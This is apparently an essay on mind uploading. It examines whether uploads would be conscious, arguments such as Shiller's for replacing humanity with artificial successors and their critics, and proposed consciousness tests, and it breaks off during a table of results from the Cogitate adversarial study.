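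Suppose that a billion people upload and that each has an independent 20 percent chance of dying from a technical fault. About 800 million will survive. The chance that all of them die is effectively zero, and even in a group of ten it is only about one in ten million. Now suppose that the procedure always works as designed, but there is a 20 percent chance that digital copies are not conscious. Each person faces the same odds, and the expected number of survivors is still 800 million. But the uploads now all succeed or fail together, so there is an 80 percent chance that everyone survives and a 20 percent chance that nobody does, however many people upload.

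Spreading copies across planets also doesn't reduce the risk that none of them are conscious. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention that a person with one copy on Earth and another on Mars could survive the destruction of all life on one of the planets, but a copy's location wouldn't affect whether it has experiences. Running some copies on brain-like chips would offer some protection if integrated information theory is true, but none if consciousness requires living tissue.

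A population would also find it hard to learn from its mistakes. If a technical fault killed one patient in five, clinics would notice within days and most customers would stay away. Unconscious uploads would give no such warning, because they would still say the procedure had worked. The last person to upload might hear this from a billion earlier uploads and still face the same 20 percent risk as the first.

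## The view that replacing biological humans would be acceptable or good

Agar's wager is about what people risk for themselves when they upload, but some philosophers are more interested in the world that would follow. They think that if artificial beings could live better lives than humans do, it might not be a tragedy for biological humans to die out, and perhaps people should even plan for it.

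The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most direct argument for this view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument is about newly designed creatures, not copies of existing people, so it applies to uploads only with some changes.

### Shiller's argument

Shiller argues roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
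2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the worst human flaws.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Letting humanity die out could cost the people alive at the time fairly little, and artificial creatures would make better use of the same resources.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, people should make humanity extinct and devote the available resources to its successors.

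The human flaws that the second premise refers to are physical and mental. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people's bodies wear out, and people want things they can't have and are often cruel to one another. Someone designing replacements for humans wouldn't have to give them these flaws.

Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle, and he derives it from a principle that most people already accept, that it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain. Suppose people today could become slightly richer by ruining the climate. Doing so would also affect who meets whom and which children they have, so the people born into the ruined climate would not otherwise have existed, and none of them could complain that they would have been better off. Most people still think that ruining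 the climate would be wrong. Shiller argues that if it is, we should also make the future much better when doing so requires only a small sacrifice.

He gives two reasons for linking the two. First, our choices affect who will exist in the far future, so we can hardly raise or lower the well-being of any particular person who will live then. We can only choose between a group that will live well and a group that will live less well, and it makes little difference whether we call this benefiting or not harming. Second, almost every large policy does the distant future some harm, so if benefits didn't count, we could adopt hardly any policy.

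The second reason shows only that benefits to future people matter to some degree, which is much less than Shiller needs to justify ending a species. The first reason is stronger, but one could answer that people are already on a certain course, and that making the future worse than it would be on that course needs a justification that continuing doesn't. Shiller replies that there may be no definite course when the future depends so much on what we choose. That may be true of some choices, but it is less convincing here, because most people would presumably go on having children unless somebody persuaded them to stop.

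To limit the harm, Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether people would have a duty to replace themselves, calling it only "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He compares replacing humanity to the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who can choose between possible children should choose the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference whether that child is biological or made of silicon.

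Replacement might still be very bad for the last humans. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that many people would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value if they knew humanity was about to end. Even David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, allows that the last generation might be so miserable that creating a few more people to soften the decline would be justified. Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. This might comfort them if they believed the progeny were conscious, but a false belief would comfort them just as much.

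Shiller also considers three reasons for keeping humans as they are or improving them:

- Imperfections may give human lives depth. He replies that we are unlikely to have exactly the right ones. Nobody teaches their children to handle money badly so that later financial security will mean more to them. If some weakness did make life better, designers could include it.
- Medicine and genetics might remove our flaws instead. Shiller expects that starting from scratch would be easier than repairing bodies that evolution didn't make easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food, land and space.
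- Humans add to the variety of the world. Artificial creatures could vary far more, he says, and people could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities.

### Where the argument depends on experience

Shiller assumes that artificial minds will be conscious, and he says he can't properly defend this assumption in his paper. The assumption also matters to his third premise, which is about the well-being of future generations. If these minds feel nothing and well-being requires experience, their lives can't be better than ours, and the Future Beneficence Principle gives no reason to create them.

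Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think that we may never know whether we have created artificial minds. But he rightly warns that anyone who rejects his conclusion only for this reason hasn't answered the moral question, and might have to accept replacement if science later showed that the machines were conscious. Still, he recommends replacement only once we can create artificial creatures with better lives, and we can't tell whether we can do that if we can't tell whether a machine is conscious.

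Uploads fit Shiller's first premise better than newly designed creatures do. He notes in a footnote that we think animals have experiences because they behave like us and similar processes produce that behavior, and that the same reasoning could apply to machines. A whole brain emulation would resemble us more closely in this way than a mind with a different design.

His second premise fits uploads badly. An accurate copy of a jealous man will be jealous. Uploading would end ageing and disease, but removing jealousy or cruelty would mean editing the copies, and each edit would make them less accurate. Unedited uploads would live longer than we do but keep our vices, so the case for replacing the species with them is much weaker than the case for replacing it with a population free of those vices.

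### Machine descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec put forward a related but more optimistic idea before Shiller, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). He predicted that robots would pass through four generations and reach human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. Humanity would then, he wrote, have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. In the meantime, he expected a "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race", in which taxes on robot industries would fund a pension for everyone and the retirement age would gradually fall towards birth.

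Moravec had put it more starkly in his book *Mind Children* (1988), which describes a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted on organism.earth). He argues that this isn't oblivion, because parents have always died and left the world to their children, and he sees machines as another kind of children.

Ordinary parents can take for granted that their children will have experiences, but the comparison leaves this out. Moravec's talk mentions consciousness only in passing. He says that a robot that simulates its next action, and changes its plan if the result looks bad, has "a kind of consciousness". A functionalist might see this as a first step toward consciousness, but for Searle or Tononi it would show only that the robot plans ahead.

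The idea of giving up biological children persists. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, recounts a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload themselves instead. This is one guest's paraphrase of one host, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

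### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are more cautious. They think humans have great value and that people should try to prevent their extinction. But they propose that if runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, humanoid robots could at least carry on part of what was valuable about humans.

Lavazza and Vilaça take as their model Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother fears that her sick daughter will die and prepares a robot to take her place. A robot would watch a person, learn to reproduce their voice, knowledge, tastes and affections, and take in their memories as stories, images and sounds. Because humanity could never agree on which people and traits to pass on, they would let a machine-learning system choose, which they hope would be less biased than a committee.

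Lavazza and Vilaça make clear in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024) that making these robots isn't uploading. The robots would be closer to the chatbot trained on a diary than to an emulation, and Schwitzgebel and Pober would count them as consciousness mimics. Lavazza and Vilaça expect that the robots probably wouldn't be conscious in the way humans are, but still think making them would be better than leaving nothing.

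Torres objects in a footnote that the proposal is a kind of "digital eugenics". Vilaça replies in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026) that Torres elsewhere uses the term for people who want to do away with biology altogether, and that he and Lavazza never proposed this. He is mostly right. His original paper with Lavazza briefly imagines conscious successors who would build a more just and less violent society, but describes this as unattainable at present. Lavazza and Vilaça aim to save something from a disaster, whereas Shiller would end a species that could have continued.

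*AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024) raises a more practical objection, suggesting that the effort of creating successors might be better spent on preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that people can do both, just as they take precautions against fire and also buy insurance. Erler accepts that some insurance may be wise, but asks how much a world of such successors would be worth.

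### Whether uploads would still be humanity

People disagree about replacement partly because they mean different things by "humanity". Torres and Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, both discuss definitions broad enough to include machines. Nick Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include our descendants, even non-biological ones, if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. If uploads are conscious, full conversion wouldn't be human extinction on any of these definitions.

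Two people can agree that we must avoid human extinction while one of them is working to replace *Homo sapiens*, because they can define "humanity" differently. Torres points out that, under Bostrom's definition, humanity would survive even if a superintelligent machine killed every human, since the machine would be intelligent and come from Earth.

These definitions differ on whether unconscious uploads would count as humanity. By Bostrom's wording, a civilisation of them would, because intelligence depends on what a system can do. He probably wouldn't welcome this, because he describes a successful upload as one that preserves consciousness. Ord's definition gives no clear answer unless we know whether something that feels nothing can be a moral agent. Greaves and MacAskill's definition works best, since most people would deny that a system without experience has a moral status like ours.

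Finneron-Burns tests the definitions on imaginary disasters. If a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, *Homo sapiens* would survive, but she suspects many people would say humanity hadn't. The same goes for a world where everyone's life is wretched. These cases suggest that humanity consists of what humans can do and how well they live. Conscious uploads could reason, make discoveries and enjoy themselves, so it is hard to say what would be wrong with Shiller's proposal.

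She avoids this result by including human bodies in her definition of humanity, along with reason, culture and flourishing. Humanity would therefore end if uploads replaced us, however capable they were. To explain why bodies matter, she uses Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Which species writes music may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but it may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

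Shiller compares this sort of attachment to a bias in favour of one's own sex or race. That seems too harsh, because people can care especially about their own family without thinking other families matter less. But kinship may not depend on having a human body. A woman whose brother has uploaded might feel much closer to the upload than to a biological stranger, at least if she believed the upload was conscious. Williams's point could then be a reason to include uploads.

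Finneron-Burns also says that, on her account, intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. Taken literally, this implies that a world full of happy uploads is no better than an empty one, which is hard to believe. The opposite mistake is to treat uploads as people without argument, which a critic at Econlib (2016) accused the economist Robin Hanson of doing in *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of uploads.

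### Going extinct and being extinct

Changing the definition of humanity doesn't change what would actually happen to anyone. Torres offers a more useful distinction between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct, and sorts views about extinction into three groups:

- On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, because people suffer or die too soon.
- On *further-loss views*, the state is also bad, because of everything that would then be missing.
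- On *pro-extinctionist views*, the state would be better than carrying on, for example because there would be no more human suffering. Nearly everyone in this group still opposes killing people to get there.

Vilaça fairly criticizes Torres for not explaining why these are the main positions, but the distinction between the process and the state is useful even without the framework.

Torres discusses a superintelligence that kills everyone, but uploading makes the difference between the first two groups even clearer. Suppose all biological humans make nondestructive copies of themselves, freely decide not to have children, and die peacefully in old age. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened, whether or not the copies are conscious. On a further-loss view that values happiness, nothing has gone wrong if the copies are conscious and happy, but the loss could be immense if they feel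 nothing.

Many people would find it hard to accept that the unconscious case isn't bad at all. Someone with an equivalence view could say that the last humans were harmed by a false belief about who would come after them, or that their most important wish went unfulfilled. But this makes the loss depend on what a few billion people happened to want. It seems more natural to say that they wanted experience to continue because it was worth continuing. Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view but has some sympathy with further-loss views.

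### What would be lost if uploads are conscious

Scheffler thinks that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. In a passage that Torres quotes, he lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would disappear with humanity. Conscious uploads could continue most of these. Their jokes and friendships would be as real as ours, and they could dance in virtual or robotic bodies, though a dancer might feel that it wasn't the same without the physical risk.

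Other parts of embodied life would be harder to keep. An upload could have the sensations of pregnancy or of eating an apple from its own garden, but no child would be growing inside it and there might be no garden. People who think only experience matters would have nothing to regret as long as the sensations were as good, but anyone who wants to have a child, and not just to feel as if they were having one, would lose something.

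Uploads might lose some bad things too. Finneron-Burns supposes that uploads in robot bodies wouldn't feel physical pain because they would have no nerves. This is doubtful for a faithful emulation, which would copy the brain's mechanisms for pain. Many people who have lost a limb still feel pain in the missing limb.

Conversion would also affect which traditions survived. Religious communities that forbid uploading would leave no uploads, so their customs would disappear with their last members or survive only as something others had studied. Even very happy uploads from other communities might not be able to replace these communities.

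People who refuse to be replaced are a problem for Shiller's argument. He says that nobody should force them, but one of his reasons for replacement is that human bodies use too much land and energy. If the people who refuse keep their share of resources and go on having children, humanity doesn't die out, and Shiller's successors have to do without those resources. If they have to give up their share, replacement is no longer a small sacrifice for the people alive at the time. Letting a small token community stay biological wouldn't solve this if millions of people wanted to.

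These losses matter, but conscious uploads with long and healthy lives could plausibly make up for many of them. Another question, raised in the first section, is whether the uploads would be the same people. Erler calls extinction "benign" if humanity disappears but its members live on in another form. If destructive uploading kills the original people, full conversion is not benign in this sense, even if the copies are conscious and happy.

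### Whether anything without experience has value

If only experience has value, converting everyone to unconscious uploads would destroy all the value in human life and create none. Some value might survive outside humanity, since Lavazza and Vilaça note that sentient animals could outlive us and might eventually evolve into self-aware beings. But Shiller says in a footnote that replacing all animal life as well would be about as plausible, because wild animals suffer so much. If we replaced both humans and animals with his artificial creatures, and those creatures turned out to feel nothing, we would have ended all the experience we know of.

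Some people think that things other than experience have value. Erler lists several that might be good in themselves, such as getting what one wants, being virtuous, knowing things and having valuable relationships. He also considers whether a person could survive as an unconscious machine. This would be possible on a psychological view of identity if memories, beliefs and desires can be defined by what they do, because an unconscious upload could then have them. In that case, good things could go on happening to the person after human extinction.

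Erler thinks this makes sense but isn't very persuasive. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge or played the piano brilliantly. We might finish an ambitious novel, but neither we nor anyone else would consciously read it. He also asks whether a world would have much value if machines like AlphaZero, the game-playing program, advanced science and culture with nobody aware of it.

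The sleepwalker example may be a little unfair, because it makes us imagine someone slow and confused, while an unconscious upload would be as quick and charming as the original. Even if we imagine that instead, most people probably wouldn't give up anything to get the extra years. The novel is a better example for the other side. A dying writer might well want a machine to finish her book, and on some views this would be good for her. But she is a conscious person, and the machine would be carrying out her wish. A civilisation of unconscious uploads could carry out the wishes of the dead for a while, but that wouldn't make the millions of years that might follow valuable.

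It is less clear whether the uploads' own desires would count. If wanting something is only a tendency to bring it about, then a chess program wants to win, and few people think winning is good for the program. Anyone who says an unconscious upload's desires matter has to explain how they differ from the chess program's. One possible answer is that they are more complex, but it isn't obvious why a complex tendency should matter morally if a simple one doesn't.

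Knowledge is probably the strongest candidate for something that would have value even without consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça count the advancement of knowledge as a source of value in addition to sentience, and they think unconscious machines might be better at it than we are. Derek Parfit described people who care less about the sum of happiness than about the sciences, the arts and moral progress. For them, unconscious uploads that completed physics would have achieved something valuable. The arts would lose more of their value, because nobody would experience them. Moral progress would also lose much of its point, since cruelty and injustice matter largely because of how they affect their victims.

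Lavazza and Vilaça also value moral behaviour. A robot that gave up one of its parts to help a friend, as Klara does, would be doing something good even if it had no moral feelings. They conclude that such robots would have a value between a tool's and a sentient being's. But helping a friend is usually good because it makes the friend better off, and it isn't clear that anyone would be better off in a world without experience.

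Someone can also think that knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, but only as parts of a conscious life. This view fits Erler's examples well. It explains why most of us want more from life than pleasant feelings, and why the same achievements seem so empty when nobody is there to experience them. If this view is right, replacing humans with unconscious copies would be a complete loss even if experience is not the only thing that matters.

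In their reply to Erler, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça concede that a "zombie" AI that blindly carried out orders wouldn't preserve the value that humans have. The successors they envisage would be valuable largely because they could look after the human heritage and create new forms of life that might become conscious. They might do this by restarting evolution from simple chemicals, or by combining computers with living tissue grown from human brain cells.

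On this account, the robots are valuable for what may come from them later, like a seed bank. That could justify building them if humans were about to die out anyway, but it is a much weaker justification for full conversion. Lavazza and Vilaça's robots could be given instructions to bring consciousness back, but a civilisation of unconscious uploads would see no need to, because every one of them would say it was already conscious.

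### Illusionism

The two cases so far have assumed that whether an upload feels anything is a further fact, beyond how it works. Illusionists deny this. The philosopher Keith Frankish, who popularised the name, argues that experience as philosophers usually describe it doesn't exist, and Dennett defended a similar view. They accept that people see colours and suffer from toothache. But they think the brain misrepresents its own activity, leading people to believe that seeing and suffering involve private inner qualities that no physical description could capture. Graziano's attention schema theory could explain how this belief arises.

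On this view, when someone bites into a lemon, their brain detects the acid, makes them wince, brings back memories and leads them to judge that the taste has a special sourness they can't put into words. Once scientists have explained all this, there is no sourness left to explain. An accurate upload would do the same things when it tasted a virtual lemon, so there would be no further question about whether it *really* tasted anything, just as there is none about whether a simulated computer really computes.

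If illusionists are right, an accurate emulation of a person can't lack whatever consciousness the person had, so replacing all biological humans with such emulations couldn't end human experience without anyone noticing. A less accurate copy could still fall short. A robot that only learned to imitate someone's complaints about toothache, for example, might lack most of what goes on in a person with toothache. Illusionism therefore offers little support for replacing people with Lavazza and Vilaça's robots, or with uploads that engineers have adjusted until the family says they sound right.

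Illusionists also have to explain why suffering matters. They can say that pain is bad because it takes over a person's attention, spoils whatever they are doing and makes them desperate for it to stop. An accurate upload would have states with the same effects, so its pain would matter too. If a cruder copy had only some of these reactions, there might be no hidden fact about whether it suffered, and people would have to decide how much to care about it.

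Most people find illusionism very hard to believe. It seems more certain that a toothache hurts than that any theory of the brain is true. Illusionists reply that their theory predicts this feeling of certainty, since people would not be able to see through the illusion. This makes the view consistent, but it won't convince someone who thinks the hurting is what needs to be explained.

An illusionist could also conclude, more bleakly, that if the inner qualities don't exist, human lives never had the value people thought those qualities gave them. But that wouldn't be a reason to prefer brains to computers, because a person and an accurate upload of them would both lack that value.

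## Whether anyone could tell if an upload is conscious

Asking an upload whether it is conscious would not settle the question. Kurzweil expects uploads to make people laugh and cry, and to "get mad if others don't accept their claims". Agar, who quotes him, points out that Searle would predict the same behaviour. The man in the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, but he convinces everyone outside that he does. An upload's ability to persuade people that it is conscious doesn't show that it is, just as a mortgage lender's skill at persuading customers doesn't show that they can afford the house.

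### What an upload's word is worth

An upload that felt nothing wouldn't be lying when it said it was conscious. Human liars usually know they are lying, and Agar notes that the upload would have no such awareness. A person challenged to say whether she is conscious examines her own mind and becomes convinced that she is. Her upload would go through the machine equivalent of the same process and reach the same conclusion, so checking it for signs of dishonesty would be pointless.

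Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, makes the problem precise:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | conscious) / P(claim | not conscious)

Statisticians call the fraction at the end the likelihood ratio. If 90 percent of people with an illness test positive for it, and so do 3 percent of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 30 and turns even odds of having the illness into odds of 30 to 1.

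A faithful upload of an ordinary person will almost certainly say that it is conscious whether or not it is, because the emulation copies whatever processes in the brain made the person say so. Its answer is therefore almost no evidence either way, and anyone who was 60 percent sure that it was conscious before asking should still be about 60 percent sure afterwards. If the answer is exactly as likely in both cases, no number of interviews should change that estimate.

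We can believe other people when they say they are conscious, without calculating how likely it is, because their brains have the same material and organisation as our own. An upload shares only the organisation, so we have reason to treat its claim differently, even if doing so may seem unfair.

What an upload says about itself also depends on what the original person thought. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival. One respondent said that a faithful emulation of someone who liked the idea of emulation would still like it, while a copy of someone with philosophical doubts would be uneasy to learn what it was running on. A faithful upload of Searle would be as sure of its own experience as Searle was of his, but it would also remember his argument that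 no program can have experiences.

Testimony can still reveal a copying fault. If an upload says that music has turned into noise, or that the left half of the room is missing, something has probably gone wrong, because the original person had no such complaint. For a fair test, engineers would have to hold back some evidence. They could adjust the upload using half of what the family remembers and test it against the other half, much as Shiu's team tested its fly model on behaviour it hadn't been adjusted to fit.

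Even if an upload said it felt nothing, that would mainly be evidence that the copy was inaccurate. People with Cotard's syndrome, a rare delusion, insist that they are dead or do not exist, although they plainly have experiences. A faulty but conscious upload might be similarly wrong about itself.

Behaviour can also be evidence against theories that predict uploads would behave differently from the originals. If uploads of mathematicians kept proving new theorems as well as the originals did, Penrose's view would become less likely, but Searle's and Tononi's would be unaffected.

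### Replacing part of a brain and asking the patient

Replacing only part of a brain might be a better test, since most of the original person would still be there to notice a loss. In Agar's example, neuroscientists remove the parts of a patient's brain that do arithmetic, preserve them so they can put them back, and install an implant that calculates by similar methods. Then they ask the patient to multiply 5 by 5 and say whether it feels different.

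Agar doubts that the patient could tell even if Searle were right. When people multiply, they are aware of arriving at the answer and getting ready to say it, but that awareness doesn't belong to the parts the surgeons removed. There may be no particular experience of multiplying itself. The patient could do the sum slowly, by starting at 5 and adding 5 four times, and would then be aware of passing 10, 15 and 20. But an implant that calculated without conscious experience could send those numbers to the conscious part of the brain, and the patient would notice nothing odd.

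He compares a series of such operations to Alzheimer's disease. Patients often discover that they have lost an ability only when they fail at something they used to do easily. If the implants did everything the lost parts used to do, no such failures would alert the person, and their mind could shrink without their noticing.

*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes the philosopher's chip test. Doctors temporarily suppress one small region of the brain and let a silicon chip do its work. The patient introspects and says whether anything has gone missing. The doctors stop if something has, and otherwise move on to the next region. The technology passes if chips replace the whole brain without the patient noticing any loss. Each chip has to be smaller than any region that a theory treats as the basis of consciousness, so that experience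 would shrink in stages and leave somebody able to report the loss. The test can use any experience. Most people would expect to notice if red disappeared, but few could say what it is like to multiply, so multiplication is probably a poor choice.

Schneider would take a full pass as good evidence that silicon can support consciousness. A failure would be weaker evidence against it, since the engineers might have connected a chip badly, and she would blame the silicon only if the chips kept failing over many attempts. Unlike Chalmers, she doesn't assume that the chips are functional duplicates of the neurons. She expects them to differ from neurons in fine detail, and it is an open question whether they could match the brain even on a larger scale. She also sets aside "sham" chips designed to deceive the rest of the brain, because she thinks they would be hard to make.

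But an ordinary, well-made chip could mislead the brain without anyone intending it. Udell and Schwitzgebel imagine a brain with an introspection module that queries other regions and uses their responses to judge what the person is feeling. A chip has replaced the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. Because the engineers built the chip to send the same signals as that region, it responds to the query in the usual way. The patient concentrates hard and sincerely reports still feeling thirsty, even if the feeling is gone. Real introspection is certainly more complicated, but the same thing could happen in a more realistic model.

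Udell and Schwitzgebel call the general difficulty an "audience problem". Schneider wants a test because she doesn't trust a person with a fully silicon brain who says, "I'm still conscious." But the test itself relies on patients' reports. Anyone who distrusts the first kind of report should distrust these too, for the reason Pober and Schwitzgebel give in the case of Joe, and anyone who trusts such reports doesn't need the test. A sceptic can also ask whether a half-silicon patient is introspecting at all or only appears to be. This doubt remains even if, as some philosophers think, genuine introspection can't be wrong because the judgement contains the experience it is about.

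Schneider could reply that experience would start to disappear early, when the patient's brain was still nearly normal. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume this. Even if experience did start to disappear early, the patient might not notice by introspecting, and a slow change can be easier to miss.

The objection seems right, but the chip test still has a more modest use. An upload made in one step might reproduce a person's behaviour with a very different internal organisation, such as one where signals travel only forwards, and this could be hard to detect from outside. Chips that have to work alongside living neurons at every stage would have less room to differ from the brain's organisation, so supporters of integrated information theory might want to use the gradual procedure as a quality check.

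Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, extend the problem to every experiment of this sort. They consider the view that living tissue matters for consciousness in itself, even if a machine processes information in exactly the same way. On that view, a chip could end or alter a patient's experience without changing anything the patient said or did. Scientists learn what people experience from their reports, or from measures checked against reports, so no experiment could support the view.

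Their real-life example is a blind patient who described simple visual experiences when implanted electrodes stimulated the visual part of the brain. They say that someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can never be sure that the patient really saw anything. But the electrodes acted on living neurons, so even a strict biological naturalist can accept that those neurons produced an experience. An implant that replaced the neurons would be a better example.

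Klatzmann and Doerig accept that the view might be true, but they consider it useless to science. The same experiments can't support the opposite view, functionalism, either. If a patient would report the same experiences whether or not a chip had removed them, the report can't show that they are still there. Functionalists therefore have to rely on arguments such as Chalmers's that a patient like Joe is too strange to be possible.

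### Joining a living hemisphere to an artificial one

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes connecting a machine to a person's brain so that the person can tell from their own experience whether the machine is conscious. He starts from Roger Sperry's work on patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. Because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, patients could typically name an object on the right after the operation but not one on the left, though they could still pick that one out with the left hand. Sperry concluded that these patients had two separate streams of consciousness.

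Watanabe described an early form of his test in a 2014 talk, *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*. A 2020 lecture abstract in OIST's *Career Exploration* describes it more fully. Researchers build an artificial hemisphere that contains whatever mechanism they think produces visual consciousness, then connect it to a person's remaining biological hemisphere. If the person then sees the left and right halves of a scene as a single whole, Watanabe concludes that the artificial hemisphere is conscious and that its consciousness has joined with the person's own.

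The connection has to be much better than any existing brain implant. According to Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, Watanabe would cut the three bundles of fibres that link the hemispheres and insert a thin chip with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the chip and attach to it. The chip could then read from and write to all the fibres needed to combine the two streams of consciousness. None of this exists yet, though Watanabe thinks the hardware could be ready in about a decade if the work goes well.

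The conclusion depends on what he calls the "master-master" assumption, that in a normal brain each hemisphere is conscious of its own half of the scene. If that is true, the living hemisphere can't experience the machine's half, so the experience of that half must be in the machine. But if one hemisphere could experience the whole scene using information from the other, the artificial hemisphere could supply that information without being conscious, like a camera, and the person would still see everything.

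Watanabe's experiment assumes that the person experiences the half of the scene handled by the artificial hemisphere, but the evidence for this is still the person's own judgement. If the artificial hemisphere sends the living one exactly the signals that a natural hemisphere would have sent, the living neurons will do what they would have done anyway, and the person will be convinced that they see the whole scene, whether or not the machine feels anything. Some people who go blind in half of their visual field after a stroke don't notice, much like patients with Anton syndrome. The person in Watanabe's experiment wouldn't even bump into things, so their behaviour wouldn't reveal any missing experience either.

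In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), Watanabe writes of "seeing for ourselves", but a researcher who tried the procedure would get no better evidence than someone else's report, because the researcher's conviction would come from the same living neurons with the same inputs. The researcher would probably find the experience more persuasive than a report, though it's not obvious that they should. A complaint that half the world had vanished would be more informative, but only about engineering, since it would show that the machine or the connection wasn't sending the right signals.

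Watanabe also wants to use the procedure for uploading. Oxford's Practical Ethics blog describes how surgeons would separate the two hemispheres and connect each to an artificial hemisphere that starts out empty. Memories would pass into the machine as the person recalled them. When the biological hemispheres died, the artificial ones would carry on, and researchers would join them. Someone worried about being replaced by a twin may prefer this to having their brain sliced, because there is no moment when one stream of activity stops and another starts, but it gives them no better guarantee that the artificial hemispheres feel anything.

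### Questioning a machine that has never heard of consciousness

Schneider and Edwin Turner propose a test based on conversation for machines that aren't copies of anybody. Even young children easily understand ideas such as life after death and films about two people swapping bodies. Schneider thinks this comes naturally to us because we know firsthand what it is to have experiences. If a machine grasped these ideas just as readily without having learned them from humans, the best explanation might be that it had experiences too.

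In the procedure, which Udell and Schwitzgebel also describe, developers first keep an intelligent machine off the internet and prevent it from learning much about consciousness or the brain. They talk to it only through a text terminal and ask questions that avoid words like "soul" and "mind". One of Schneider's examples is "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" A machine that answers such questions fluently passes. Failing doesn't show that a machine lacks consciousness, since a human infant would also fail.

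It would be hard to decide how much the machine should know. It needs some idea of survival to understand the question, and words for feelings to give a suitable answer. If it knows too much, it can work out what a human would say. Udell and Schwitzgebel assume for the sake of argument that some level of knowledge in between would be suitable.

Critics object that a machine could pass the test without being conscious. It might connect deletion with not surviving, not surviving with death, and death with sadness, and so reply that it would be sad, using the same mechanical processes it uses for everything else. People who doubt that silicon can support experience already think such processes could produce a convincing imitation, so isolating the machine gives them no reason to change their minds. The test might persuade someone with a narrower worry, such as that the machine was only repeating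 remarks it had read.

The test suits uploads very badly. An upload of an adult would remember films, funerals and arguments about the soul. Engineers would have to remove decades of memories to make it ignorant enough for the test, and the result would no longer be a faithful copy of anyone. They could instead copy an infant's brain and raise the copy in isolation, but that would be monstrous if the copy were conscious.

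Even isolating the emulation wouldn't help much. Isolation is meant to rule out imitation, but an emulated brain doesn't need to imitate anyone. If something in the structure of human brains leads people to invent souls and afterlives, an emulation with the same structure would invent them too, whether or not it felt anything, so the likelihood ratio would again be close to 1.

### Testing theories in living brains

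Scientists might get round these problems by first finding out which theory of consciousness is true of humans and then applying it to uploads, but they are a long way from doing so. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, says the question of whether AI systems can be conscious is intractable for now if tackled directly, partly because no scientific theory of consciousness is generally accepted. She recommends studying how conscious these systems seem to people. This may well be a better use of researchers' time, but someone deciding whether to upload needs to know whether the upload would actually be conscious.

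The Cogitate consortium tested two leading theories of consciousness against each other and reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment, including Dehaene for global neuronal workspace theory and Tononi and Koch for integrated information theory. They agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

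The 256 participants looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture was easy to see and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, participants watched for two rare targets, either a particular face and object or a particular letter and shape, so only two of the four categories mattered for the task at a time. This helped the researchers separate brain activity linked to seeing a picture from activity linked to doing the task. They used scanners that track blood flow in the brain for 120 participants, sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields for 102, and electrodes inside the skull for 34. They refined their analysis on a third of the data and then tested the predictions on the rest.

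| What the researchers measured | Global workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity carries information about the picture | The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carries information about both the type of picture and its orientation | The back of the brain carries the most, and adding the front doesn't help | Information about the type of picture in both places; information about orientation at the back, but mostly not in the prefrontal cortex |
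| How activity changes while the picture is visible | A short burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Steady activity at the back for as long as the picture is visible | Lasting activity at the back that reflected how long the picture was visible; generally no prefrontal burst when it disappeared |
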